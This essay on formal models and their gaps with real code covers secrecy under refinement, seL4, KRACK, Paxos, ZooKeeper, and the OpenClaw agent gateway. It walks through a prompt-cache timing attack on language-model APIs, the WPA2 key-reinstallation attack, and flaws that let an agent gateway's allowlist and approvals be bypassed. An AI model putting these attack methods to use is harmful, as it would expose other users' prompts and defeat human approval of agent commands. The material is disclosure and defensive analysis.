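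Code that keeps both outcomes possible can still leak the secret. Suppose the code outputs the secret bit h 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise. Like the model, it can produce either output for either secret. But if the two secrets are equally likely, the output reveals about 0.92 bits of information about h. A model that lists possible outcomes without their probabilities cannot distinguish this program from one that outputs a fair coin flip.

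### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a system's whole set of behaviours. An ordinary property corresponds to a set of permitted behaviours, while a hyperproperty corresponds to a set of permitted systems, each represented by its set of behaviours. A system whose set of behaviours is T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

Refinement can remove behaviours, so it is safe for H exactly when removing behaviours can never violate H:

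if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H

Some secrecy conditions pass this test. Observational determinism requires that if two behaviours initially look the same to an unprivileged observer, they continue to look the same. If every pair of behaviours in a system meets this condition, so does every pair in a system with only some of those behaviours. The free-choice model above does not meet it, because it can produce 0 in one run and 1 in another. An engineer who checked the model for observational determinism would therefore find the problem before anyone wrote the code.

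Generalised noninterference, a weaker condition designed for nondeterministic systems, does not always carry over from a model to conforming code. For any two behaviours, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the observer sees in the other. The model that chooses its output freely satisfies this condition. The code that outputs the secret h conforms to that model but violates the condition, because it has a behaviour with secret 1 and a behaviour with output 0, but none with both. Refinement removed the behaviour that combines them, and secrecy depended on it.

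Lamport and Schneider describe the difference in terms of quantifiers. A hyperproperty stated using only "for all behaviours" survives refinement, whereas one that also uses "there exists a behaviour" may not. Like secrecy, mean response time over all of a system's behaviours is a hyperproperty that refinement may not preserve. An implementation can conform to a model with a good average while keeping only the slow behaviours.

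Even a hyperproperty that survives refinement protects only what the observer sees in the model. Lamport and Schneider illustrate the mapping f with a model that shows characters on a screen and code that draws pixels, and they warn that a secrecy condition translated through f may not be useful for the code. If two secrets produce the same characters in slightly different shades of grey, f maps both screens to the same text. The secrecy condition then holds, although anyone looking at the pixels can tell the screens apart.

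### Preserving secrecy

The safest remedy is to remove from the model every choice that an observer could see before proving secrecy. Murray and colleagues did this for seL4, a kernel of 8,830 lines of C that can divide a machine into isolated partitions. Their secrecy condition, nonleakage, compares two runs from different starting states. If those states agree on the scheduler's private data and on every partition allowed to send information to partition p, p must have the same contents after the same number of steps in each run.

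Murray and Sewell point out in *Above and beyond* that the earlier proof that the C code refines its specification left open the possibility that the specification itself was insecure. Murray and colleagues therefore proved nonleakage for the specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort that a direct proof about the code would have taken.

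This method requires a specification with no nondeterminism visible to user programs, because an implementation could make any visible choice depend on a secret. The team found several visible choices that the specification left open and the kernel made using data on its heap. They added the missing detail to the specification and repaired the refinement proof. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the information-flow proofs took 26.

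The work also exposed real channels between partitions. A capability is a token that grants access to an object, and the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. One partition could therefore learn whether another still held a capability for the same object. The team closed this channel with a configuration rule that keeps a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can delete it. They also had to change the scheduler because the original one's decisions leaked information, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*. The finished proof assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct, and it does not cover timing channels, including those created by a shared processor cache.

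Another approach is to strengthen the definition of conformance. In the one-bit example, code that always outputs 0 and code that always outputs h both refine the model, but only the second reveals the secret. A secrecy-preserving refinement would accept the first and reject the second, for instance by letting the programmer remove an option only if it is removed for every value of the secret. Clarkson and Schneider cite earlier work on such methods for particular information-flow policies. For hyperproperties that require further behaviours to exist, Lamport and Schneider's general condition is equivalence, so the code must be able to do everything the model can, and a gateway that refuses every command no longer conforms.

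An engineer can also check pairs of runs directly. TLA+ deals with one behaviour at a time, so it cannot state a hyperproperty directly, as Wayne explains. The engineer can get around this by putting two copies of the system into one specification, with separate variables x₁ and x₂, and checking an ordinary property of the combination:

Spec(x₁) ∧ Spec(x₂) ∧ □(in₁ = in₂) ⇒ □(out₁ = out₂)

The formula requires two copies that always have the same public inputs to always have the same public outputs, whatever their secrets are. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this construction, known as self-composition, works for any hyperproperty whose violation always shows up in a fixed number of finite runs. If k runs are enough to show a violation, the engineer needs k copies. Lamport and Schneider extend the method to hyperproperties that require a further behaviour to exist, though the engineer usually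 has to supply a refinement mapping to construct that behaviour.

The main difficulty is the number of states. The gateway model with ten commands has about a million, so two copies can have about a trillion, although requiring their inputs to match removes many of these. The check also rejects some harmless systems. A program that outputs a fair coin toss reveals nothing secret, but two copies can get different results. The engineer can avoid this false alarm by treating the toss as an input that both copies share.

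The two copies may also need different numbers of internal steps to produce the same output. For observational determinism, Lamport and Schneider add stuttering steps so that the visible changes occur at the same step in both copies. As a result, the check does not detect differences in how long the copies take.

### Prompt caches and time

AI services have leaked information in this way. To answer a prompt, a language model first computes intermediate results for each token (a short piece of text). In the usual architecture, a token's results depend only on that token and those before it, so a provider can store them and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, should make the answer start sooner without changing it. If customers share a cache, an attacker who gets an unusually fast reply to a prompt can infer that somebody else recently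 sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Suppose an engineer models such a service with a set of cached prompts and a step that returns Answer(p) for prompt p and adds p to the set. For simplicity, the answer depends only on the prompt. The engineer then compares two copies of the model. The victim sends p in one copy and a different prompt q in the other, and the attacker sends p in both. The attacker receives Answer(p) both times, so the check passes. Refinement preserves observational determinism, so code that conforms to this model also has it with respect to the answers. But the attacker can also time the responses, and the model cannot express this leak because it has no variable for time.

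*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. The researchers compared two kinds of run on the real service. In one, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each a separate token, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. In the other, an account sent a fresh random prompt that could not be in the cache. They limited replies to one token, so that the response time was almost entirely prompt processing. They collected 250 timings of each kind and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether both sets came from the same distribution. They reported caching only when the chance of so large a difference without it was below one in 100 million, and used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests.

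The tests checked for caching first within one account, then between accounts in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated accounts. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts in a way the tests could detect, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. For most of the affected services, the victim had to send the prompt only once. Only OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts text into lists of numbers, and the same model on Microsoft's Azure needed as many as 25 requests, perhaps because each server had its own cache. A test with 25 victim requests per sample cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

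Individual timings were informative but noisy. Most services scored around 0.8 on average precision, which measured how well the timings separated the two kinds of run. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect separation would score 1. An attacker who trusted only the fastest replies would almost always be right but would miss many cached prompts. Accuracy fell to chance as either the prompts or their shared beginning got shorter.

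This is much less than reading other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts token by token and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's own request may put the prompt into the cache. Gu and colleagues think an attack could be easier if the attacker already knows most of the text, as with a standard form that users fill in with personal details.

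The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, so the results describe the services as they were at that time. The researchers recommend a separate cache for each user. This prevents the leak between users and should keep much of the speed gain, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could also delay cached replies to match uncached ones, but then caching would save computing without benefiting users.

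An engineer can represent this leak without modelling time in seconds by letting the attacker see one extra bit that records whether the reply came from the cache. The comparison of two copies then fails after two requests in each, because the attacker's prompt p is in the cache in one copy and not in the other. With a separate cache for each user, the bit no longer depends on what the victim sent, so the check passes. The engineer must still recognise that response time is an output.

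Even the assumption that caching leaves the answer unchanged was slightly wrong. When Gu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model, each number in the fast replies usually differed from its normal value by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001. They suspect the cache stored its numbers at lower precision. If users share a cache, an attacker might use these differences to recognise a cached prompt even if the provider delayed every fast reply.

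## How a model and its code come to differ

A property carries over from a model only to code that conforms to it, as premise 3 requires. The two can differ in six ways:

| Divergence | What it is | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted detail | The modeller left out something that the design describes and that matters for security | Add the detail to the model, and an attack appears |
| Unpublished mechanism | The code needs a mechanism that the published design does not cover | Look for the mechanism in the design, and there is nothing to model |
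| False atomicity | The model does in one step what the code does in several | Stop the code partway, and its state matches no state of the model |
| Missing path | The code has threads or branches that the model lacks | Split the model's steps as finely as the code's, and the faulty run is still missing |
| One-sided change | Drift: the code or the model changed and the other did not follow | Compare earlier versions, and they agree |
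| Mistaken belief | The model covers the behaviour but has described it wrongly from the start | Replay a run of the model in any version of the code, and the code does something else |

The rows for false atomicity and missing paths describe how the model and code differ, while the other rows describe how the difference arose. A bug can therefore belong in two rows, as several of the ZooKeeper bugs below do.

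### An omitted detail: the WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. When a client such as a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and both derive a fresh session key from a shared secret and two random numbers. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) distinguishes deriving a key from installing it. A device starts encrypting with a key it has derived only after installing it.

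Installing the key also resets a packet counter. The sender uses the key and the current count to generate a string of random-looking bits, k, and combines it with the packet by exclusive or (⊕). If two packets m₁ and m₂ use the same key and the same count, they also use the same k, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows one of the packets can then work out the other.

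In 2005, He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell published a proof that the handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no count repeats under the same key. The 2017 attack, which Vanhoef describes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, makes the count repeat:

1. The client receives the third handshake message, replies with the fourth, and installs the key.
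2. The attacker, who is relaying messages between the two devices, blocks the fourth message.
3. The client starts sending encrypted packets, and its counter goes up.
4. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
5. The client installs the same key a second time. Its counter resets, and its next packets reuse counts it has already used.

The attacker can decrypt and replay packets under the most common of WPA2's encryption schemes, and can also forge them under the other two. Some Linux and Android clients were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggests, and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

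Vanhoef concludes that the attack does not violate the 2005 proof, because the key stays secret and the attacker cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. The proof does not model when a device should install the key. The pseudo-code in the original standard also explained how to process certain messages but not when. A later amendment defined the client's states, and it tells the client to accept a repeated third message. Windows and iOS 10 were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they rejected the repeated message, in violation of the standard.

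The proof's defenders agree about what it covered. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a response from a company that does formal verification, argues that the omission was intentional, since every proof covers only part of a system, and that a careful reader could have used the proof's limits to decide where to look for attacks. It sees the danger in overclaiming, when researchers announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" and readers think the proof is broader than it is. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, also says the proof appears to be correct. In his account, people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two combined.

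A client can therefore conform to the 2005 model and still be vulnerable. If the mapping f discards everything about installation, the second installation is a stuttering step, and the key remains secret throughout. But users wanted their traffic to be secret, and that depends on a condition that cannot be stated in a model without a packet counter. The omission thus caused premise 1 to fail, while premise 3 still held.

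Cremers and colleagues restored the missing detail by modelling installation, the counters and what an attacker gains from a repeated count. They used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols against an attacker who controls the network. Without countermeasures, the 2017 attack is possible in their model. The countermeasures needed this kind of check because, in 2018, Vanhoef and his co-author Frank Piessens had found ways around both their own first countermeasures and the one the standards body had adopted. Some of these new attacks used a power-saving feature that seemed irrelevant to security. Cremers and colleagues included this feature too, and proved that certain later countermeasures are sufficient in their model.

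### Unpublished mechanisms: Paxos at Google

Installing a key was part of the WPA2 standard, so a modeller could have included it, but engineers also add mechanisms that have no published design. *Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007) describes building a new database for Chubby, a service that provides locks and small-file storage to Google's other systems. Chubby typically runs on five replicas, which use the Paxos algorithm to agree on the order of changes. Paxos has published correctness proofs and fits on a page of pseudo-code, but Google's implementation took several thousand lines of C++, largely because a production system needed many extra features and optimisations.

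One addition dealt with damaged disks. In Paxos, replicas promise to ignore messages from out-of-date coordinators, and the algorithm assumes these promises survive a crash because they are stored on disk. But disks sometimes lose data, and a replica that loses its record of a promise may break it. The engineers therefore had a replica with a damaged disk rejoin as a non-voting member until it had observed one complete round of agreement that started after it began to recover.

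The engineers also wanted the leading replica to answer read requests without contacting the others, so they gave it a lease, a period during which the other replicas do not accept another leader. This made the system depend on clocks, so the leader treats its lease as ending slightly early in case the clocks drift apart. To add and remove replicas, the engineers had to work out details that the literature had neither spelled out nor proved correct.

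Chandra and colleagues conclude that after such extensions "the final system will be based on an unproven protocol." The proof of Paxos still holds, but only for a smaller algorithm than the one in production. When the team tested the system with random simulated failures, they found subtle protocol errors, including some in two of the extensions, the code for changing the set of replicas and the modifications for damaged disks. They found more bugs only by running the test on several hundred machines, and some of these took weeks of simulated running time to find.

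The published models of newer algorithms have similar limits. Raft is another algorithm for keeping replicas in agreement. Its TLA+ specification covers the core protocol but not snapshot installation, replica replacement or corrupted network packets, according to *finding bugs in raft implementations* by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing. An engineer who finds such a mechanism in the code has to design and verify a protocol for it, which is much more work than copying an omitted detail into a model.

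### False atomicity and missing paths: ZooKeeper

ZooKeeper is a service that other distributed systems use for coordination. It has a TLA+ specification based on its source code, but *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the specification was too coarse to reveal several serious bugs.

ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, and the others become followers. Each leader's term has a number, called an epoch. When a new leader takes over, a follower must record the new epoch, bring its transaction history up to date, and send an acknowledgement. The published protocol, Zab, requires the first two to be atomic, meaning nothing can come between them. The specification put all three into a single step, but the Java code performs them one after another.

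If the follower crashes after the first action, it restarts with a new epoch number and an old history. The original model treats the actions as one step, so it has no state with this combination. When Ouyang and colleagues modeled the actions separately, TLC found a 21-step run that loses data.

Splitting this step did not reveal all the bugs. ZooKeeper's code puts the transactions in a queue for another thread to write to disk, so the follower can acknowledge the new leader while the transactions are still in memory. To represent this, Ouyang and colleagues had to add the queue as a new variable and the logging thread as a separate action. TLC then found another bug that loses data, also after 21 steps.

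A model can keep some sequences of operations as a single step. Ouyang and colleagues treat a sequence as atomic if it starts by reading something from outside the thread, computes internally, and ends by writing something that other threads or servers can see. This is safe because other threads and servers can't see the intermediate results. The update to a follower's epoch doesn't meet this condition because a crash can expose it before the history is updated. The separate check and write in the pairing store don't meet it either.

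Both kinds of omission seem to be common. Ouyang and colleagues inspected TLA+ specifications for five other systems, including MongoDB and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, and found that the specifications often left out concurrency within a single server. TLA+ makes this easy because every action is atomic, so a modeller can put a series of related operations into one action.

Adding the missing detail to the whole specification would have made it too slow to check. TLC could not finish checking even the original specification in ten days with a standard three-server configuration. Because ZooKeeper works in phases, the researchers merged the eight actions for electing a leader and preparing to synchronise into one. They used the checking time this saved to model synchronisation and normal operation in detail.

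They compared five versions on ZooKeeper 3.7.0, with three servers, two transactions, and up to two crashes and two network partitions. TLC stopped at the first violation or after 24 hours:

| Version | Leader election | Synchronisation and normal operation | Time | Distinct states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | Original | Over 24 h | 2.27 billion | Unfinished, no violation |
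| 1 | Merged | Original | 12 min 20 s | 17.6 million | Passed |
| 2 | Merged | Interruptible step | 1 min 15 s | 2.2 million | Violation |
| 3 | Merged | Interruptible step and threads | 11 s | 77,179 | Violation |
| 4 | Full | Interruptible step and threads | 8 h 32 min | 968 million | Violation |

Version 1 passed model checking even though the code was faulty. TLC explored every state within the bounds and found no violations, but it found violations in the more detailed versions under the same bounds. A longer search of Version 1 would not have helped, because the model did not include the faulty runs.

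The method found six bugs in ZooKeeper 3.9.1 that could lose data, leave servers with inconsistent data or make synchronisation fail. TLC found each in less than two minutes, and the researchers confirmed the bugs by replaying the runs in the real code. Five of the six required the interruptible step or the threads, so TLC could not have found them with the original specification, however long it ran.

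The original specification had also passed a conformance check, which generated random runs from the model and replayed them in the code while a coordinator controlled the order of events. The check compared only runs that the model could produce, so it could miss anything else the code did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Changing only one side

The ZooKeeper bugs are also examples of drift. Ouyang and colleagues trace most of them to performance optimisations that programmers had been making since 2017. These moved the code away from Zab's rule that a follower must update its epoch and history together, while the published protocol stayed the same. The optimisations caused more than ten bugs that lost data or made it inconsistent, and some of the accepted fixes caused new bugs.

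This made the bugs hard to fix. The researchers translated four proposed fixes into the detailed model, and TLC found a violation in each within five minutes. All the bugs involved the same message from the leader, so a programmer who fixed one in isolation could easily make another harder to fix.

The researchers eventually changed both the protocol and the code. They removed Zab's atomicity requirement and instead required a follower to update its history before its epoch. A crash between the two updates then leaves the follower with a new history and an old epoch, and the revised protocol satisfied all ten of its invariants in checks that included such crashes. They changed the code to follow the new order and to write transactions to disk immediately at this point. ZooKeeper has merged the fixes.

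When a model and its code differ, engineers have to decide which to change. Ouyang and colleagues found a weaker rule that was still safe and that programmers could implement. Restoring the old model's rule would have meant making two updates atomic in code that had long since stopped treating them that way, and editing the model to match the code would only have reproduced the bugs.

A team can also arrange for some changes to reach both the model and the code automatically. Chandra and colleagues wrote the core of their algorithm in a small language for describing state machines and built a compiler that translated it into C++. Late in the project, they had to let replicas leave the group and rejoin it, which the original algorithm prohibited. Changing the algorithm took about an hour, and adapting the tests took three days. The compiler kept the description of the core from drifting from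 the compiled code, but it did not prevent drift in the hand-written code around it.

### Models of what the designers believed

A model can include the right part of the system and still describe it incorrectly. ZooKeeper's specification allowed a follower to carry on after receiving a message committing a transaction at a certain point during synchronisation. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed such a run in the code, it threw an exception and abandoned the synchronisation. Somebody had already reported the problem, but it remained unresolved.

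The researchers adjusted the specification to record the failure, so that TLC would not explore what happens after it. This made the model accurate, but the bug was still in the code. They also found ordinary modelling mistakes, such as incorrect conditions and assignments that led to states the code could never reach. In those cases the code was right and only the model needed correcting. The replay reveals only a mismatch, so an engineer must still decide which behaviour was intended.

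Designers can make the same mistake without writing a formal model. A few months after releasing their new database, Chandra and colleagues realised that it did not behave in the way Chubby relied on. Chubby relied on an operation failing if the leading replica lost its position before the operation finished. But a replica could lose its position and regain it during the operation, and the operation would succeed. A model of Chubby based on its designers' expectations would have shown the operation failing every time the replica lost its position. The fix required a substantial rework of the code that connected the two systems.

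A mistaken belief can make a model differ from its code even when neither has changed, so reviewing recent edits will not reveal it. Reading the model may not reveal it either, if the reader shares the belief. Someone has to compare what the model predicts with what the code does.

### When leaving something out is safe

None of this makes abstraction a defect. A model that included everything would be as hard to understand and check as the program itself. For a property of single behaviours, leaving something out is safe if two conditions hold:

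1. The property that the engineer cares about can be stated using only what remains in the model.
2. Whatever the omitted part does to the remaining variables, the model permits.

The second condition ensures that the code conforms to the model, with f discarding the omitted part, so the property also holds for the code. WPA2 failed the first condition because the 2005 model could not express the requirement that a count must not repeat. ZooKeeper failed the second condition because interrupting the code produced a combination of epoch and history that the model did not allow.

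The gateway's approval rule has an omission that satisfies both. The model leaves out how a person decides whether to approve a command and allows any command the agent has requested to be approved. R ⊆ A can still be stated, and a real person can approve only some of the commands that the model allows, so the result holds whether the reviewer is careful or approves everything. The extra approvals in the model may cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation of this rule.

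Ouyang and colleagues apply a related test when they simplify one part of a model to study another. They keep every variable that affects when the studied part can act, every variable the two parts share, and all updates to those variables. For example, they could drop the record of each server's current vote, because only that server uses it. They had to keep the variable that records whether a server is a leader or a follower, because synchronisation depends on it. They sketch a proof that the studied part then has exactly the same runs as before.

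This guarantee relates one model to another. If both wrongly treat an operation as atomic, simplifying one preserves the mistake, so the researchers also check each version against the code.

### The cost of detail

A new variable with k possible values can multiply the number of states by up to k, although the actual increase is often smaller. In the ZooKeeper comparison, a complete search covered 17.6 million states with the original synchronisation step and 24.2 million with the interruptible one, an increase of 38%. With the full model of leader election, TLC took about 2,800 times as long to find the first violation in the most detailed model of synchronisation, and it could not complete the search in 24 hours.

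Adding detail to a model lengthens checking mainly when the system is correct. If a detailed model contains a shallow bug, TLC may find it in seconds, as it did in version 3. But TLC must search the whole model before it can report a pass, so an engineer who wants evidence that a repair worked has to wait for the full search.

Writing the model also takes time. Ouyang and colleagues list 18 hours for merging the election actions, 8 for the interruptible step and 40 for the threads, though they also say the whole effort took no more than 40 person-hours. One person did the work, starting from an existing specification and already familiar with ZooKeeper's code and TLA+. A team without these advantages would probably need much longer.

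The researchers acknowledge that maintaining several versions of a model can be more expensive than maintaining one, and they recommend repeating the conformance check whenever the code changes. Most changes are local, so an engineer can usually update the detailed model of the affected part and leave the others alone. Adding detail to a model narrows the abstraction gap, but it also makes the model become outdated more easily. If a programmer moves some work from one thread to another, a specification of the protocol may remain accurate while a specification of the threads becomes wrong.

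## A worked case: the OpenClaw agent gateway

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model run commands on its owner's computers and answer messages on services such as Telegram and Slack. The project is young and changes quickly, and it has a published set of formal models and a long public record of security flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a central gateway that receives messages and sends commands to nodes, which are privileged programs on the owner's machines. A node checks each command against an allowlist, looks up its approval, and runs it.

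### The claims and their models

OpenClaw first listed its TLA+ models on 26 January 2026, and added the last three groups in this table the next day:

| Subject | Claim | Green runs | Red runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway exposure | Opening the gateway to other machines without authentication increases the risk of remote compromise, and a token or password blocks unauthenticated attackers | 2 | 1 |
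| Commands on nodes | A command needs an allowlist entry and, if the owner has configured it, live approval, and nobody can replay an approval | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing | Requests from unknown senders expire and stay within a cap | 2 | 2 |
| Group chats | Where the agent responds only to mentions, an unauthorised control command cannot bypass that rule | 1 | 1 |
| Session isolation | Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the owner links or configures them otherwise | 1 | 1 |
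| Overlapping pairing requests | The cap holds, and repeated requests create no duplicates | 4 | 4 |
| Incoming events | All messages from one event keep its identifier, and a retry does not cause a second processing | 4 | 4 |
| Session settings | Fixed rules decide which setting takes priority and when sessions merge | 2 | 2 |

The 18 green runs are checks that should pass, and the 17 red runs are negative models.

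OpenClaw calls the collection a "security regression suite". A regression suite normally reruns a program after each change to check that old faults have not returned. These runs check the models instead, so a new fault in the TypeScript code cannot make a run fail unless the model is first updated to match.

The documentation gives three caveats: the models are not the full TypeScript implementation and may drift from it (premise 3), the results hold only for the states TLC explores (premise 2), and some claims assume correct deployment and configuration (premise 5). It also states that the models do not prove OpenClaw "secure in all respects". It has no specific caveat for premise 1, that each property expresses the intended policy.

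Premise 4 is mostly unproblematic here because access-control rules carry over to conforming code, but session isolation is harder. Keeping two people's messages in separate sessions is a property of single behaviours. The owner probably also wants to prevent either person from learning what the other wrote, which is a secrecy condition that conformance may not preserve.

### Extracting constants from the code

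For a time, OpenClaw had an automatic link between the models and the code. It was a job that ran on every pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. OpenClaw's *Formal models (informational conformance)* gives its steps:

1. Download the proposed code and the latest version of the models, which were in a separate repository.
2. Extract the tool-group constants from the code, and use them to regenerate files in the local copy of the models. These constants presumably list the tools in each group that a policy can name.
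3. Compare the regenerated files with the stored ones, and record any difference as drift.
4. Run 51 checks that should pass, then the negative models.
5. If there was drift, save the differences and post a comment on the pull request.

This conformance check is narrow but useful. Suppose a policy lets an agent use every tool in a group called "read-only", and a programmer adds a tool to that group. The code now lets the agent use the new tool, but a model with the old list does not. Extraction detects the difference at once, without anyone having to remember to check.

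The comparison covers only data, so it can miss changes in behaviour. If the programmer moves the lookup to after the tool has run but leaves the list unchanged, the constants stay the same and the job reports no drift. Judging by the job's text, the comparison used only the constants from the proposed code. Two of the 51 checks had "conformance" in their names, but the names don't show what those checks compared.

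The job also depended on people acting on its warnings. According to its comment, the check did not block merges "yet", and programmers who had intended the change should update the models repository. The job compared each pull request with the latest models. If someone merged a change without updating them, later pull requests would get the same warning even if they were unrelated, and programmers soon learn to ignore warnings like that.

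The job's checks were even looser for the negative models. It continued whatever their results, so it could still have succeeded if one no longer revealed its fault. It also left out `pairing-race` and its negative model, which cover the race in the pairing example above, although the documentation lists both.

OpenClaw deleted the job no later than mid-March 2026. OpenClaw's *CI*, the commit that removed it, has a one-line message that gives no reason.

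### Changing claims and an unreachable repository

In May 2026, OpenClaw still told readers to copy the models repository and run TLC themselves. By July, it reported that GitHub could not find the repository. In the October documentation, OpenClaw describes the models in the past tense, removes the instructions for running them, and tells readers to ask the maintainers for a current location. It also says there is no automatic integration with the main code "yet", without mentioning the deleted job.

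The models may still exist in private or in somebody's copy, but the documentation now gives only the name of each check and a sentence or two about what it is supposed to establish. Readers cannot look up the invariants, bounds or variables, which they would need to judge premises 1 and 2.

One of the claims changed between July and October. The July documentation states that OpenClaw keeps direct messages in isolated sessions by default. The October documentation states that all of one owner's direct messages share a single session by default, and that anyone whose agent receives messages from several people should choose an isolating setting. Both versions list the same two green runs and two red runs.

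Someone may have updated the models and kept their names, the models may never have included the default setting, or the old description may have been wrong from the start. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without the repository.

The new default also seems to conflict with the separate session-isolation claim, which OpenClaw did not change. If two people write to an agent with the default setting, their messages apparently go into the same session, even though nobody has linked or configured anything. The claims are compatible if only the owner writes to the agent, but that is an assumption about the environment, and it fails when a user adds a second person to the inbox.

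### The security record of the code

Security advisories are public notices of vulnerabilities. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and classify them by component:

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command allowlist and approvals | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
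| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text supplied to the language model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and communication between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found 602 published advisories by 15 May. They recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of these, of which the advisories labelled 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest class was authorisation bypass, with 77.

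These totals are weak evidence about the quality of OpenClaw's models, even though the models also deal with authorisation, the gateway and commands on nodes. OpenClaw became popular very quickly, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as an unusually visible target for security researchers at a time when it had no mature process for handling their reports. A less popular program with as many flaws would have fewer advisories. The totals also omit unreported flaws, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Many advisories fall outside the listed claims, and OpenClaw does not appear to have published a mapping from advisories to models.

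In 13 of the 35 channel advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, the code that checked senders against the allowlist accepted a display name or username, which users can change, instead of requiring a permanent account identifier. A model that represents each sender by a fixed symbol cannot contain this flaw, because its senders cannot change their names. In the Telegram code, programmers had treated matching by username as a feature and had written a test for it, which passed. The fix reversed the test's expected result.

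Three flaws in the command allowlist had a similar cause. The allowlist code checked a command's text, but the shell, the program that runs commands, could interpret the same text differently. A formal model that only labels each command "allowed" or "not allowed" omits the text, so it can't represent this mismatch.

Suwansathit and colleagues think the main underlying problem is that OpenClaw makes trust decisions separately in each component, and often at each place in the code that needs one, instead of through a shared policy check. This makes it harder to show that the code conforms to a model. A model can express the approval rule once, as a condition on a single action, but the code conforms only if every place that can run a command enforces that condition.

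Static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, can help with part of this. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two existing tools and tested them on 217 advisories published after a cutoff date. The tools' standard rules detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the flaws, and the added rules raised this to 66.8% and 75.1%. These rates are generous because any alarm in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection. On the current code, only 6 of 50 sampled alarms matched the vulnerability pattern their rule targeted.

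The rules were poor at detecting flaws that depend on the intended policy. If a list of forbidden addresses lacks an entry, the code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what the list should contain. A specification can state the intended policy, but someone still has to compare the code with it.

### An approval used on the wrong node

According to its documentation, OpenClaw gives approvals tokens "to prevent replay, in the model". On 2 March 2026, an advisory reported that an approval for one node could be reused on another node belonging to the same operator's gateway. The code did not explicitly tie an approval to its intended node. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the advisory's entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.9 out of 10. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.22-2 and was fixed in version 2026.2.23.

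"Replay" can mean using an approval twice or using it somewhere the approver did not intend. A design can prevent one and allow the other. The model below, which has one command and one approval, is an original illustration of this, not a reconstruction of OpenClaw's model.

```
---- MODULE NodeApproval ----
EXTENDS Naturals, Sequences
CONSTANT Nodes
VARIABLES phase, target, log

Init == phase = "idle" /\ target = "none" /\ log = << >>

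Request(n) ==
  /\ phase = "idle"
  /\ phase' = "pending"
  /\ target' = n
  /\ UNCHANGED log

Approve ==
  /\ phase = "pending"
  /\ phase' = "approved"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<target, log>>

\* Unbound version: any node can use the approval, once
Run(n) ==
  /\ phase = "approved"
  /\ phase' = "used"
  /\ log' = Append(log, n)
  /\ UNCHANGED target

\* Bound version: only the requested node can use it
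RunBound(n) == n = target /\ Run(n)

NextUnbound == Approve \/ \E n \in Nodes : Request(n) \/ Run(n)
NextBound   == Approve \/ \E n \in Nodes : Request(n) \/ RunBound(n)

UsedOnce  == Len(log) <= 1
RightNode == \A i \in 1..Len(log) : log[i] = target
====
```

The variable `target` holds the node named in the request, and `log` lists the nodes where the command has run. UsedOnce forbids a second use of the approval. RightNode requires every run to be on the node the person approved. Each behaviour ends once the command has run, so the engineer must switch off deadlock detection.

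With one node, the unbound version has four reachable states, and both invariants hold in all of them. With two nodes, a laptop and a server, TLC finds a violation of RightNode in three steps:

| Step | phase | target | log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | none | empty |
| Request(laptop) | pending | laptop | empty |
| Approve | approved | laptop | empty |
| Run(server) | used | laptop | server |

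The person approved a command for the laptop, but it ran on the server. UsedOnce still holds in all nine reachable states because the approval was used only once.

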